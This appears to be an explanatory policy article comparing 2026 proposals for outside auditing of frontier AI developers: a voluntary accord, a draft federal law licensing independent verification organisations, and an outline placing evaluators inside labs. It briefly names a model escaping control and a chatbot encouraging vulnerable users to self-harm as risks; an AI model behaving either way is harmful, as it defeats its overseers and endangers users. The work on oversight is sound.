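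The companies may settle some of those questions themselves, since they agreed to meet regularly to set standards. OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA can expel a firm from the business because federal law requires most brokers to join. A developer expelled from a voluntary AI body could keep selling its models.

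The argument for flexibility is strong for test methods and technical qualifications but much weaker for conflicts of interest. A ban on assessing controls one designed and a duty to disclose the assessor's fees would not go out of date as models improved. The six companies could have agreed to both without committing to any particular test.

### Independent verification organisations

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), an assessor with a federal licence (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the discussion draft in Congress, dated 2 June 2026. It shows how a government could define the assessors while leaving their methods open.

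The audits would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The count includes operations from the first training run and later training, but not those the model uses to answer questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that training computation alone is a poor guide to capability, because developers can also improve results by giving a model more computing power during use.

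The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods and how it would keep them up to date. The director could issue a licence only after finding that the plan was adequate for every type of catastrophic risk in the law and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry.

The first audit would be due within a year of the law's passage, with another every six months. The IVO could ask for unredacted documents, interviews with staff and access to systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules to protect its secrets, but the IVO's report would have to describe any significant limit on its access. A senior member of the IVO would sign the report, which would go to the director.

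The IVO would also have to keep monitoring between audits. If it found that a model change had invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to tell the director. The director could order extra audits, for example after a serious incident, or set conditions under which a developer needs continuous oversight.

Unlike the accord, the draft addresses whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. It defines an acceptable level of safety as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which could permit a lot of danger. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected loss of $1 billion, so it could pass if its expected benefits were worth $5 billion. An IVO would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and the developer would have a strong incentive to argue that the benefits are large and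 the risk is small.

The director would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe. The risk of losing its licence would give the IVO a reason to be strict, as insurance is meant to do for AIUC. But the developer would still hire the IVO, and presumably pay it, so the IVO would get its income from the industry it must be independent of. The draft requires the director to write rules on funding, and those rules would have to deal with this conflict.

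### Evaluators inside laboratories

An auditor who visits every six months may miss decisions that a developer makes within hours. CDT notes that some proposals would place outside assessors inside AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 outline for legislation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes evaluators inside laboratories. It would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training.

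An evaluator working in the company's offices could watch staff use a new model months before its release. The evaluator could also see whether staff investigated alerts or closed them unread, which someone reviewing documents might never learn. This arrangement resembles level 3 of the assurance scale, at which auditors review major decisions as the company makes them.

American bank regulators already station examiners inside the largest banks, and move them between banks so that they don't come to see problems as a bank's staff do. An evaluator stationed inside an AI developer would face the same pressure and would depend on the developer's engineers to explain how its systems work. It would help if someone other than the developer paid the evaluators and could replace them, and if the evaluators could report to the government without the developer's approval.

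Amodei's company would have to obey such a law, which makes the proposal more credible in one way. The company could also benefit if the rules were too expensive for smaller rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

### How the proposals compare

| | White House accord | Draft Great American AI Act | Amodei's proposal |
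|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, with six companies signed up | Discussion draft from June, not law | Outline for legislation |
| Who approves assessors | The company that hires them | A federal director | Would depend on the law |
| Who can remove them | The company that hires them | The director, by revoking their licence | Would depend on the law |
| Who receives the findings | The company's board committee | The director | Would depend on the law |

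The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters of any bill it hasn't passed will have to start again in the next one.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT)'s *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that experts still disagree about which risks matter most and struggle to build tests that measure what they intend to measure. CDT has set out eight conditions for effective outside assessment. It also warns that a badly designed system could miss the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

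The draft law would do the most to avoid the first failure, because a federal official would have to approve an assessor's methods for each catastrophic risk. Under the accord, a developer and its assessor could agree on a narrow scope. Amodei's evaluators would be well placed to notice unlisted risks if they could look wherever they wanted.

Both the accord and the draft cover everyday harms poorly. The accord names cyberattacks, weapons and models that break into systems. The draft covers only risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from certain causes, such as help with weapons or a model that escapes control. A chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves could fall outside both. *Frontier AI Auditing* would include such harm, along with addiction to AI.

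The accord is also the most likely to protect companies more than the public. Under it, a developer could advertise that an independent assessor had examined its controls, even if only the board committee had read the findings. Under the draft law, a federal official would also see the findings, including any description of what the developer had refused to show the assessor.
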